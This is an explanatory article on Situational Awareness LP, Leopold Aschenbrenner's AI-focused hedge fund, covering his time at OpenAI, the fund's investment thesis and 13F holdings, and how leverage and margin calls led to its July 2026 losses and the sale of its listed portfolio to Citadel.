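# Situational Awareness LP: Leopold Aschenbrenner's AGI investment fund

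## What is Situational Awareness LP, and who founded, backed and runs it?

Situational Awareness LP is a San Francisco hedge fund that invests on the belief that artificial intelligence will transform the economy within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2024 and named it after his essay series, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. According to its letters to investors, the fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and then lost about two thirds of its value in July. It sold most of its publicly traded holdings to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund firm, to repay its lenders.

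The fund survived and still manages more than $10 billion, according to *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, a November 2026 Hedgeweek article based on Financial Times reporting. Most of that is in private investments, including a stake of roughly $5 billion in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Aschenbrenner told investors in a letter of 24 November 2026 that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). For now the fund has stopped borrowing and is not taking new money.

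### How a hedge fund works

A hedge fund pools money from wealthy people and institutions and invests it under looser rules than those for funds open to the public. Its investors, called limited partners, share in gains and losses, but they don't pick the investments and can't lose more than they put in. The manager picks the investments and collects fees. According to FINTRX's database entry on the firm, *Situational Awareness LP*, these fees include both a percentage of the assets and a share of the profits. Hedge fund investors can often withdraw money a few times a year, but TBPN Digest (2025) reported that Aschenbrenner's investors agreed to lock up their money for years, which is unusual.

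Hedge funds can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. To open a short position, a fund borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. If the price goes up, the fund pays the difference.

They can also use leverage, which means borrowing or using derivatives to hold more than their investors' money could buy. If a fund has $1 from investors and borrows $3 to buy $4 of shares, a 10% rise in the shares earns 40 cents, a 40% return on the investors' dollar, while a 25% fall wipes that dollar out. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital before the July losses.

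The lender is usually a prime broker, a bank that finances hedge funds and holds their securities as collateral. It acts before the investors' dollar is gone. Prime brokers typically want the investors' share to stay above 20 to 30% of total assets, according to Valyu's *Situationally Unaware* (2026), a briefing on the fund's near-collapse. The fund in the example would breach a 20% floor after its holdings fell just over 6%. The bank would then make a margin call, a demand for more collateral, and could sell the shares itself if the fund didn't pay. A lock-up only restricts withdrawals by investors, so it wouldn't prevent this.

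### Aschenbrenner before the fund

Aschenbrenner had no record of managing money when he set up the fund. He grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19, and did research on economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, a foundation set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to pay for work on biosecurity, AI and other large-scale problems. Its four-person team expected to give away billions of dollars.

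FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so did the foundation. Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune, in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, that some of the foundation's money had come from FTX's looted customer accounts, and that there is no evidence the foundation's staff knew. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had known Bankman-Fried was "extremely risk-taking" and intolerant of disagreement, and had clashed with him over grants, but had no idea of the fraud. He said he learned to pay attention to the character of successful chief executives.

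In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. AI companies at the time controlled their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. The method depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Aschenbrenner's example of how it could fail was a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. The team's job was to find a replacement that would still work on systems smarter than their supervisors. In December 2023 he wrote a paper with Sutskever, Leike and others on whether a weak supervisor can draw out the full abilities of a stronger model.

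### The dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He doesn't dispute that he sent a brainstorming document to three outside researchers for comment. It covered the safety and security measures needed on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He told Patel that OpenAI staff sought outside comments like this all the time and that he had removed anything sensitive first. He said that when he pressed the company to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

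The main dispute is over a separate, earlier memo in which Aschenbrenner called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft of its models and methods. He sent it to members of the board after a security incident at the company. By his account, leadership was furious, human resources gave him a formal warning, and when he was fired, he was told that the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

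OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns "and this did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. The Star reprinted the Times story as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The story supports one part of his account, reporting that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company kept the breach from the public.

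It is hard to establish what OpenAI told him in that meeting, because his account conflicts with a spokesperson's. But his claim is narrower than some retellings, such as the Transformer headline *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He didn't tell Patel that the memo was the only cause. He said the warning he had received over it turned what would have been a second warning into a dismissal, and he listed other complaints the company had made, including that he had been unforthcoming during its investigation. He also conceded that he had "ruffled some feathers". Former colleagues who spoke to Goldman remembered him similarly, some less kindly.

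Aschenbrenner gave up equity worth close to $1 million when he left, because accepting it meant signing an exit agreement he thought would limit what he could say. Sutskever and Leike quit within weeks, and the Superalignment team dissolved.

### From essay to investment firm

Aschenbrenner published the 165-page essay in June 2024, two months after his dismissal. He argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that hardly anyone outside the San Francisco AI labs had noticed. In the interview with Patel, released alongside the essay, he explained why someone who believed this would start an investment firm.

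Aschenbrenner started the firm partly to make money. He guessed that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x". He also wanted independence. He thought most people who saw what was coming worked at the labs and couldn't speak freely, but his own firm could be a "brain trust on AI" that advised important people and spoke in public. He chose a hedge fund over a venture capital fund, which buys stakes in start-ups. One of his investors told Goldman this was because he thought only the largest and most easily traded markets could absorb bets on a change this big.

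Patel brought up the technology investor Peter Thiel's fund, which a book had described as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner replied that he would try to build the same thing. He acknowledged that Thiel's fund "blew up" and that the case against his own was also that it was too theoretical. He said that not blowing up was "task number one and two".

Accounts of when the fund began differ because they use different events as the start. The blogger kiankyars (2026), working from public records, dated the creation of the legal entity in Delaware to 6 May 2024, a month before the essay appeared. The fund's website gives its founding date as September 2024, the month it first notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it would offer interests to investors. It began to handle outside money on 1 November 2024, when it made its first sale. Goldman reported that some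 former colleagues suspected Aschenbrenner had laid the groundwork while still at OpenAI. The Delaware entity was created after his dismissal, but he could have started planning earlier.

Situational Awareness LP is the adviser, which makes the decisions and employs the staff. The investors' money is in a separate partnership, Situational Awareness Partners LP, which receives offshore money through a Cayman Islands vehicle. The minimum investment is $5 million. In late 2024, another vehicle bearing the fund's name raised $25 million from 32 investors, an average of under $800,000 each, so it was probably meant for people who couldn't meet that minimum. Kiankyars could not establish exactly how it connects to the main fund.

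### Backers and capital

In his biography for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), Aschenbrenner named four anchor investors, the early backers whose commitment helps a new fund attract others. They are Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe; Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub; and Daniel Gross, Friedman's investing partner.

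These ties predated the essay. Patrick Collison reportedly met Aschenbrenner in 2021 at a dinner that a mutual contact arranged. Aschenbrenner had also written for *Works in Progress*, a magazine that Stripe funds. Friedman reportedly got in touch in 2023 after reading one of Aschenbrenner's blog posts. Goldman, who reported both contacts, did not separately explain how Aschenbrenner came to know John Collison or Gross.

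The amount the backers initially put in is unclear. The usual figure, $225 million, is often repeated but weakly supported. Syz Group, a Swiss financial firm, describes it as seed capital. Valyu attributes it in one place to the Collisons alone and in another to a group that also includes Friedman, Gross and the investor Graham Duncan. An unsigned research note, *Situational Awareness* (2026), gives it as the value of the fund's disclosed US shareholdings at launch in September 2024. That can't be right, because the fund had not yet sold any interests and its first disclosure of holdings covered the end of that December. Those holdings totaled $254.8 million, which is consistent with a start of around $225 million, but no public filing confirms the figure.

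The later fundraising is much better documented, because private funds report their sales to the SEC on a notice called Form D. By September 2025 the main partnership had sold $998 million of interests to 65 investors. By March 2026 it had sold $1.76 billion to 93 investors, and the average investment had risen from about $15 million to about $19 million.

Form D totals are cumulative counts of what investors paid in, so later losses don't reduce them. They also don't show how any one investor did, which depends heavily on when they invested. Someone who bought in shortly before July 2026 had a far worse year than the fund's 88.5% gain suggests.

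These totals also differ from the fund's assets under management. At the end of March 2026 the fund reported $9.28 billion in assets to the SEC, a gross figure that includes any assets bought with borrowed money. Investors had paid in less than a fifth of that, and gains and borrowing made up most of the rest.

A spokesperson told Goldman that the fund's investors were West Coast founders, family offices (firms that manage the wealth of rich families), institutions and endowments. Valyu also lists Jane Street, a trading firm that rarely invests with outside managers. The spokesperson said that Aschenbrenner had "almost all of his net worth" in the fund, but the adviser and people connected to it owned only about 4% of the fund in March 2026.

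### Who runs it

Aschenbrenner is chief investment officer and has firm control of the adviser. According to the March 2026 filing that kiankyars examined, he owned between 50% and 75% of the adviser and at least 75% of its general partner, the company with the power to manage it.

Carl Shulman, the director of research, was the second largest owner, with between 25 and 50%. Shulman is a forecaster and AI governance researcher well known among people who work on AI safety. He was 45 when Goldman profiled the fund, and Aschenbrenner was 23. He had some experience of finance from working at Clarium Capital, the Thiel hedge fund that Patel had raised as a warning. An August 2025 filing on the fund's stake in the data-centre company Core Scientific named him co-portfolio manager, which suggests he was involved in investment decisions as well as research. The March 2026 filing is the last clear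 record of him at the fund, and it is uncertain whether he is still there.

Nicholas Gross-Whitaker, the chief operating officer, held between 5 and 10%. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor in hedge funds who put his own money into this one, is an adviser. Duncan told Goldman that Aschenbrenner cemented his credibility in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap AI model and technology shares fell. Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following DeepSeek, judged the sell-off an overreaction, and bought. Duncan added that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong".

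The fund had a tiny staff for most of its life. It reported eight employees in a June 2026 filing, weeks before the crash, although its gross assets had already passed $9 billion in March. Hedgeweek reported that it had about 30 employees by November. The November 2026 letter lists 20 people who joined during the year, including a new chief compliance officer, Kimberly Summe. Superinvestors' *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a profile on an investor-tracking site, lists Christopher Zellner as a previous chief compliance officer.

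The fund is still looking for a chief risk officer and may need one soon. Aschenbrenner has talked to banks, including Jefferies, about borrowing again and is considering raising more outside money in 2027, though Hedgeweek reported that neither plan was final. Jefferies once turned the fund down as a client over concerns about how it hedged its positions.

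## What does the fund believe, and what has it held?

The fund describes AI on its website as "the dominant driver of global market returns over the next decade". Aschenbrenner set out the reasons in the essay, months before the fund took any outside money. Most of the fund's purchases since then follow from one chapter of the essay, about data centres and electricity.

### The argument in the essay

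The essay starts with two trends. The computing power used to train the leading AI models had been growing about threefold a year. Algorithms had also been improving, so that each year a developer needed only about a third as much computing power as the year before to get the same result. Multiplied together, the two trends give roughly tenfold growth a year in what Aschenbrenner calls effective compute.

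In the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he projected these trends to the end of 2027. OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2, in 2019) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4, in 2023), and he expected another jump of the same size, to models able to do the work of an AI researcher. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold. Growing tenfold a year for four years gives only a 10,000-fold increase, so his figure is right only if computing power grows at the top of the range he considered plausible. He also warned that the labs were running out of internet text to train on, which could stall progress.

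The growth in computing is fairly easy to measure, but translating that growth into school ages is an analogy, and Aschenbrenner called such comparisons "difficult and flawed". An investor doesn't have to accept the analogy, because if AI companies believe the trend and keep building for it, their suppliers will make money whether or not AGI arrives in 2027.

Aschenbrenner estimated what this building would cost in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. A training cluster is a large group of chips that work together to train one model. His rough figures were:

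| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Its power use | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | billions of dollars | 100 megawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and 100 gigawatts would be more than a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner thought AGI would probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less, and that the trillion-dollar one might be for superintelligence.

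Aschenbrenner concluded that power, land and permits would hold AI companies back more than chips would. US electricity generation had grown barely 5% in a decade, and long-term contracts already covered most of the supply. He wondered whether technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their power contracts. AI chips took up less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so there was room to make more. The tighter limits in chipmaking were memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors.

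Scarcity alone doesn't make something a good investment, because the price may already reflect it. Aschenbrenner wrote that AI's effect on chip shares was "still not even close to fully priced in". As evidence, he cited analysts' forecasts that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would take in $120 billion to $130 billion in 2025. He thought the figure would obviously exceed $200 billion.

In the same chapter, however, Aschenbrenner argued that the US could solve the power shortage with natural gas, using plants that take about two years to build. If he was right, owners of scarce power would earn unusually high profits only until the new supply arrived.

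### Why listed companies

Aschenbrenner's belief that only the largest markets could absorb bets of this size also fits the projections in his essay, where most of the money would go to companies that make chips, memory and electrical equipment. Many of these were already publicly traded. A venture capital fund would have had to find start-ups in the same businesses and wait years for a chance to sell. It also couldn't easily have bet against companies that AI might ruin. Fortune described the fund as betting on public companies rather than private start-ups. That was accurate at first, but the fund's largest investment is now in a private AI lab.

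### How the forecasts have turned out

The Nvidia forecast was right. The company's revenue passed $200 billion in its financial year to January 2026, which is close to calendar 2025.

Spending on AI infrastructure may have grown faster than the essay predicted. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt, who found that it already rivals the US defence budget. That budget is well above $800 billion, while the essay projected $500 billion for 2026. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, the research group Epoch AI used newer data to calculate that a data centre of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated.

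He was less accurate about who would earn the revenue. He expected an established technology company such as Google or Microsoft to reach $100 billion a year in AI sales by about the middle of 2026. The closest figure in the November 2026 letter is for Anthropic, which reached an annualized $81 billion in October, according to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter. He was about right on the size of the market, but much of the money went to Anthropic, which had been at $1 billion at the start of 2025.

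The forecast of AGI by 2027 is still open. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that the forecasts about computing and energy had held up better than the political ones. The fund's early investments depended mainly on computing and energy.

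### How to read the fund's filings

Most public information about the fund's holdings comes from a quarterly filing called a 13F. US managers must file one if they control at least $100 million of certain securities, mainly US-listed shares and some options on them. They have 45 days after the quarter ends to file, as Seward & Kissel's *2026 SKRC Compliance Calendar* (2026) explains. The fund's filing for June 2026 therefore came out in mid-August, after the fund had sold most of the listed holdings.

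A 13F omits short positions, private stakes and most foreign shares. It also omits swaps, which are contracts with a bank that give a fund the gain or loss on shares it doesn't own. It does include call options, which gain value when a share price rises, and put options, which gain value when it falls. But managers list an option at the full value of the shares it covers, which is usually far more than the option cost.

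For example, in March 2025 the fund held calls on 20,237,400 shares of the chipmaker Intel. The shares traded at about $22.71, so the filing listed the calls at $459.6 million. In December the fund held calls on the same number of shares, but the price had risen to about $36.90, so the listed value was $746.8 million. Someone comparing the totals could mistakenly think the fund had put another $287 million into Intel.

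Neither figure is what the fund paid for the calls, which isn't disclosed in the 13F. If they had cost $2 a share, for example, the fund would have spent about $40 million. The filing also omits the options' strike price and expiration date.

Puts cause a worse problem, because a 13F total adds bets against companies to bets on them. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness Partners LP*, a tracking site's copy of the filing, lists a total of $13.68 billion over 42 entries for March 2026. Options made up $9.82 billion of this, leaving about $3.9 billion in shares. Arkolith, another tracking site, split the options into $8.5 billion of puts and $1.4 billion of calls. Counting the puts as negative turns the $13.7 billion portfolio into a net bet of about $3.2 billion on falling prices.

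Even that isn't a reliable measure, because an option usually moves by less than the shares it covers. The fund may also have bought the puts to protect other chip holdings that a 13F doesn't include. But the total can't be the fund's size, because it was nearly 50% more than the $9.28 billion in gross assets the fund reported for the same date.

### What the fund has disclosed

The table gives the fund's 13F totals at five dates. Those for 2026 come from tracking sites and press reports on the filings.

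| End of | 13F total | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $255 million | Power and cooling companies |
| December 2025 | $5.5 billion | Bloom Energy, CoreWeave, Intel calls, Lumentum, Bitcoin miners |
| March 2026 | $13.7 billion | $8.5 billion of puts, with large positions against chip companies; Bloom Energy the largest shareholding |
| June 2026 | $20.2 billion | Almost entirely shares, including SanDisk, Micron, TSMC and CoreWeave |
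| September 2026 | $1.6 billion | $533 million of shares, including SharonAI; the rest options |

The 2025 holdings follow the essay closely. Bloom Energy makes fuel cells that can generate electricity from natural gas at a data centre, without waiting for a grid connection. Lumentum makes optical parts that carry data between chips. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company that rents out AI computing capacity.

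The fund has invested in bitcoin miners, which had sites with large power connections that could be repurposed. Aschenbrenner saw the same potential in aluminium smelters. Superinvestors lists holdings of $329 million in IREN and $278 million in Applied Digital at the end of 2025. Both companies had moved from cryptocurrency into AI data centres.

Core Scientific was another former miner that rented its sites to AI companies. The fund reported its stake on a Schedule 13D, which appears in PortfolioSavvy's *Situational Awareness LP SEC EDGAR Filings (CIK 0002045724)*. Investors file this form when they own more than 5% of a company's voting shares and may try to influence how it is run. So besides investing in a theme, the fund might have had a say in what the company did with its sites.

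The portfolio changed most between March and June 2026. Its listed shares rose from about $3.9 billion to $20.17 billion, and almost all the options disappeared from the filing. The June and September figures come from *AI股神爆仓后再交卷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 中华网. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the June bet, possibly because that figure covers only some of the holdings.

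After the sale to Citadel, the fund had nine disclosed positions, down from 26. It had sold all its shares in SanDisk, Micron, TSMC and CoreWeave. The small September total included some new purchases, since Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options.

### Positions outside the 13F

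The fund also shorted software companies, on the theory that AI would do the work their products support. A 13F wouldn't include these short positions, although the December 2025 filing listed a put on Infosys, an Indian company that supplies programmers and other technology staff. Witt wrote that financiers use the name "Leopold trade" for buying the companies that supply data centres while betting against vulnerable software firms.

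Some of the fund's memory investments are also missing from its filings. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a Chinese account of the letter, names Korea's SK Hynix and Japan's Kioxia alongside the American company SanDisk.

The private stakes include MatX, a start-up that designs AI chips, and Fluidstack, a neocloud. Anthropic is by far the most important. The fund first invested in Anthropic in early 2025, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported that the investment had since grown to about 14.8 times its original value. If that multiple applies to all of the roughly $5 billion stake, the fund paid about $340 million for it.

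The stake was once larger. The fund probably sold only part of it, since it still had about $5 billion of Anthropic in November, although the headline of Dina (2026), *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*, suggests that it sold everything. Dina drew on a Wall Street Journal account of the July crisis.

Reports also seem to disagree about how much of the fund is private. Hedgeweek reported in November that most of it was private. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) put the portfolio at about 70% public and 30% private "following Anthropic's IPO". Other accounts that week still called Anthropic a private holding, so the 70% probably counts Anthropic as public ahead of its IPO. In a fund of about $10 billion, that would mean $5 billion in Anthropic, $2 billion in other public investments and $3 billion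 in other private companies.

### The November 2026 letter

Aschenbrenner has kept the essay's basic growth rate of about tenfold a year. In the letter, he added evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to 晓静, he estimated that algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, had used Anthropic's internal data to estimate a 1.9-fold speed-up there, with about 80% of the increase due to AI assistance.

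From this he predicted that Claude would automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He expected roughly three years' worth of progress in 2027, with a range of two to six. Dina reported that he expects full superintelligence in 2028.

The automation dates are the weakest part of the timetable. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that he had assumed the curve behind them rather than fitting it to data. 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), a Chinese commentary, objected that much of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. It also pointed out that grid connections and the number of experiments a lab can run could hold back progress even if AI writes most of the code.

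He was just as aggressive about revenue, forecasting that OpenAI and Anthropic would together bring in more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That could mean 50,000 businesses each spending $20 million a year. 凤凰网 calculated that revenue would have to grow about sevenfold in roughly a year. At the letter's own trend of about fourfold growth a year, the labs' revenue would rise only fivefold in the 14 months from October 2026, so the forecast depends on growth speeding up.

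The bigger change from the essay is in who Aschenbrenner expects to profit. In 2024 he expected large gains for Nvidia and other suppliers. He now expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors and most of the profits to go to a few AI labs. He compared the labs to jet engine makers, which have the power to set prices. *巨亏65%后，25岁“AI股神”再放豪言* (小小, 2026) reported that he expects more than 400 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to lose most of their value.

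The fund still holds memory and computing capacity, which is compatible with the new view. Aschenbrenner expects AI to help design chips from 2028 and robots to help build data centres, which would eventually make both less scarce. 虎嗅网 described the strategy as owning scarce assets while they can still command high prices. The fund therefore has to sell before the shortage ends or investors expect it to end.

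Aschenbrenner also put the chance of an AI shutdown at 10%. With about half of its money in Anthropic, the fund could suffer enormous losses from a shutdown even if every technical forecast in the letter came true.

Gavin Baker, who runs the technology investment firm Atreides Management, disputed the claim about profits, arguing that competition among the labs would shift those profits to others. If several labs sell models of similar quality, customers can switch to the cheapest, and the gains go to those customers or to whoever supplies the labs with chips and power, so the labs could be disappointing investments even if they transform the economy.

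The essay contains some evidence for Baker's side. Aschenbrenner showed how quickly algorithms were improving by noting that the cost of getting a model to score about 50% on a test of high-school competition mathematics had dropped nearly a thousandfold in two years. But falling prices also meant that customers were getting much of the benefit. Open-source models also limit what labs can charge, and Aschenbrenner was wrong to expect them to fade.

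Anthropic's growth is the best evidence against Baker, since its sales rose about 80-fold in less than two years despite this competition. But a lab's sales can grow that fast while most of the money goes to computing rather than profit. If Baker is right, the fund's memory and computing investments would probably do better than its Anthropic stake. According to BigGo Finance, the fund may shift some of its money out of Anthropic.

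## How did the fund gain 439% in six months and then lose two thirds in one?

The fund gained 439% by using borrowed money to hold shares in AI suppliers during a boom. In July 2026 those shares fell sharply, the software companies it had bet against rose, and its lenders demanded more collateral than it could easily raise. The fund sold most of its listed holdings overnight, at a discount, to pay them back.

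### The returns

| Period | Return | What $100 became over the period |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | +47% | $147 |
| January to May 2026 | +270% | $370 |
| January to June 2026 | +439% | $539 |
| July 2026 | −67% | $33 |
| July to September 2026 | −65% | $35 |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% | $188.50 |

Journalists reported nearly all of these figures from the fund's letters to investors. TBPN Digest reported the 2025 figure, which is after fees and compares with 6% for the S&P 500. The Free Press took the five-month figure from the Wall Street Journal. The 439% is also after fees and comes from a letter the Financial Times reviewed, according to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026). Sen and Saini (2026) of Reuters saw the letter reporting the July loss. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* gives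 the last two figures, both after fees.

The fund's return for the second half of 2025 is not confirmed, but a rough estimate is possible. The Journal reported in June 2026 that the fund was up 1,000% since it opened. If that figure runs to the end of May, like the 270%, then $100 invested at the start had become about $297 by the end of 2025. The fund gained only 47% in the first half of 2025, so it must have roughly doubled over the other eight months, mostly in the second half of 2025.

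Someone who invested $100 in January 2026 had $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September. Someone who invested $100 on 1 July had $35 by then, and would need a 186% gain to break even. An investor who joined at the start of June gained 46% that month but had still lost about half their money by the end of September.

This matters because much of the fund's money seems to have arrived late. Aschenbrenner wrote in the November 2026 letter that the fund began with just over $100 million, less than half the $225 million usually cited. According to 晓静, it had more than $4 billion at the start of 2026 and nearly $40 billion at the end of June. A 439% gain turns $4 billion into about $22 billion, so the other $18 billion must be new money and whatever that money earned. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026), a commentary for the brokerage Interactive Brokers, put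 the inflows at up to $20 billion. kiankyars found that the main partnership had reported selling only $1.76 billion of interests by March, so most of the rest of the new money probably came in during the four months before the crash.

If the inflows were anywhere near $20 billion, investors as a group had paid in more than the fund was worth at the end of July, so they would have lost money overall even though the fund was reporting a gain for the year. Jane Street, a trading firm that invested in the fund, said the July losses left its stake flat on the year, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). An investor who had put in all their money by January would have been up about 80%, so Jane Street may have added to its stake during the year.

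### How large the fund was, and how much it had borrowed

Published figures for the fund's peak size range from just over $20 billion to $45 billion. Hedgeweek, following the Financial Times, gave more than $20 billion. *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* (张), a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting, gave the same figure. The CNBC report *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) called it a $24 billion fund. The Israeli news site ynet put the fund at $45 billion in early July, before the losses.

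The lower figures are probably just older. The fund grew so fast in June that an estimate from May would have been far too low by July.

A net figure of $40 billion to $45 billion seems the most likely. If $45 billion were the gross value of the fund's investments, then at three or four times leverage only $11 billion to $15 billion would have been investors' money. A 67% loss would have left $5 billion at most, but the fund kept at least $10 billion. A later article by 张 also reported that the fund's $11 billion of Micron and SanDisk shares at the end of June made up about a quarter of its net assets, which implies about $44 billion.

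Reports of the fund's leverage also conflict. Fortune, citing the Journal, reported that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of capital. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a ratio of about four to one. But according to 晓静's account of the letter, the fund held investments worth about 1.6 times its capital and short positions worth about one times its capital, for a total of 2.6 times its capital.

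The letter's leverage figure of 1.6 times is more plausible than the higher ones, at least for the start of July. Many of the fund's main shares fell by more than 30%. With four times its capital in such shares, a fund would have lost 120% of its capital in a 30% fall and owed its lenders money. At 1.6 times, it would have lost 48%, and the securities it had shorted would have needed to rise by only 19% on average to bring the loss to 67%. The higher figures could still be right for later in the month, because leverage rises when a fund loses money.

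### How the losses led to margin calls

Suppose a fund with $100 of investors' money holds $160 of AI shares and has shorted $100 of software shares. Its positions add up to $260, or 2.6 times its capital.

If AI shares then fall 20%, the fund loses $32. If software shares also fall 20%, the short positions make $20 and the fund still has $88. But if software shares rise 20%, the fund loses another $20 and has $48 left. It then holds $128 of AI shares and owes software shares worth $120, so its leverage has doubled to more than five times capital without any new borrowing.

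To get back to 2.6, it has to close about half of its positions. This means selling AI shares, which pushes their price down, and buying back software shares, which pushes their price up. A small fund's trades barely affect prices, but a fund with tens of billions of dollars in a few companies makes its own losses worse with every trade, and the prime brokers may then ask for more collateral. Sosnick thought a feedback loop like this was under way at Situational Awareness.

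The short positions were supposed to protect against a general fall in the market, but they worked badly because the fund had picked software companies that it expected AI to ruin. As AI World pointed out, this made them the same bet as the fund's investments in AI's suppliers. If investors become more optimistic about AI, the suppliers' shares should rise and the software companies' shares should fall, so the fund gains on both positions, and it loses on both if investors lose faith in AI.

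### July 2026

The month was the semiconductor sector's worst since 2002, according to Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026). Traders had begun to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. 虎嗅网's *24岁“AI先知”陨落，基金享年两岁* (2026) reported that the main index of US chip companies fell 25% and the Korean market dropped more than 30% from its peak. Faber found that Nebius, SanDisk, Micron and CoreWeave, among the fund's largest known holdings, were all down more than 35% by the morning of 30 July.

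On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that this was the best buying opportunity since early 2025. But the fund's prime brokers, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, wanted more collateral, and it was soon selling shares to raise the cash. Rival traders worked out what it owned and shorted those shares, expecting it to have to sell more. Some had heard rumours that the fund was trying to sell its Anthropic stake and had noticed odd movements in options prices, according to Globes' *צדו אותו* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Journal article.

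By Wednesday 29 July the fund was offering other investors its private investments, which are hard to sell quickly because they have no public market. 张 reported that late that night the fund agreed to sell $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares to a group led by two venture capital firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia, but pulled out on Thursday morning. Roytburg wrote that the fund kept its Anthropic stake intact. The later headline about a sale at a 20% discount conflicts with this, unless the fund sold some shares in a separate deal.

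Meanwhile, Aschenbrenner negotiated with Citadel and Millennium, another large hedge fund firm, until well past midnight. Patrick and John Collison spent hours at his offices. According to Calcalist, Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, had heard the rumours and assembled senior staff to study the fund's positions before contacting Aschenbrenner. The prime brokers had to agree to any deal.

Citadel bought most of the listed portfolio before the market opened on Thursday, at more than 10% below market prices. The sale was reportedly worth about $16 billion. Calcalist, citing Reuters, gave $16 billion as the portfolio's size before it lost 67%, but that is probably a mistake, because the fund had $20 billion in US-listed shares alone at the end of June. A 10% discount on $16 billion is $1.6 billion, or about 4% of what the fund had at the start of July, so most of the loss came before the sale.

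Aschenbrenner wrote to investors again that day. "We let you down this month," he began, and he took full responsibility. He said the fund had removed all its leverage and was still up 80% for the year, but admitted that it had come closer to a permanent loss of capital than was acceptable.

### Was it just too much leverage?

Many commentators concluded that Aschenbrenner was right about AI but had misjudged risk. Stanciuc argued that the fund had bet on a correct idea with heavy borrowing and little diversification. Cliff Asness, a founder of the investment firm AQR, joked to The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly", referring to the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets to maximize long-run growth.

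The Kelly rule is a formula for the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. On a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with even odds, the rule is to bet 20% of your money on heads each time. Betting more increases the risk and slows long-run growth. At about twice the Kelly amount the growth disappears, and beyond that the bettor tends towards ruin, even though the odds of each bet are in their favour.

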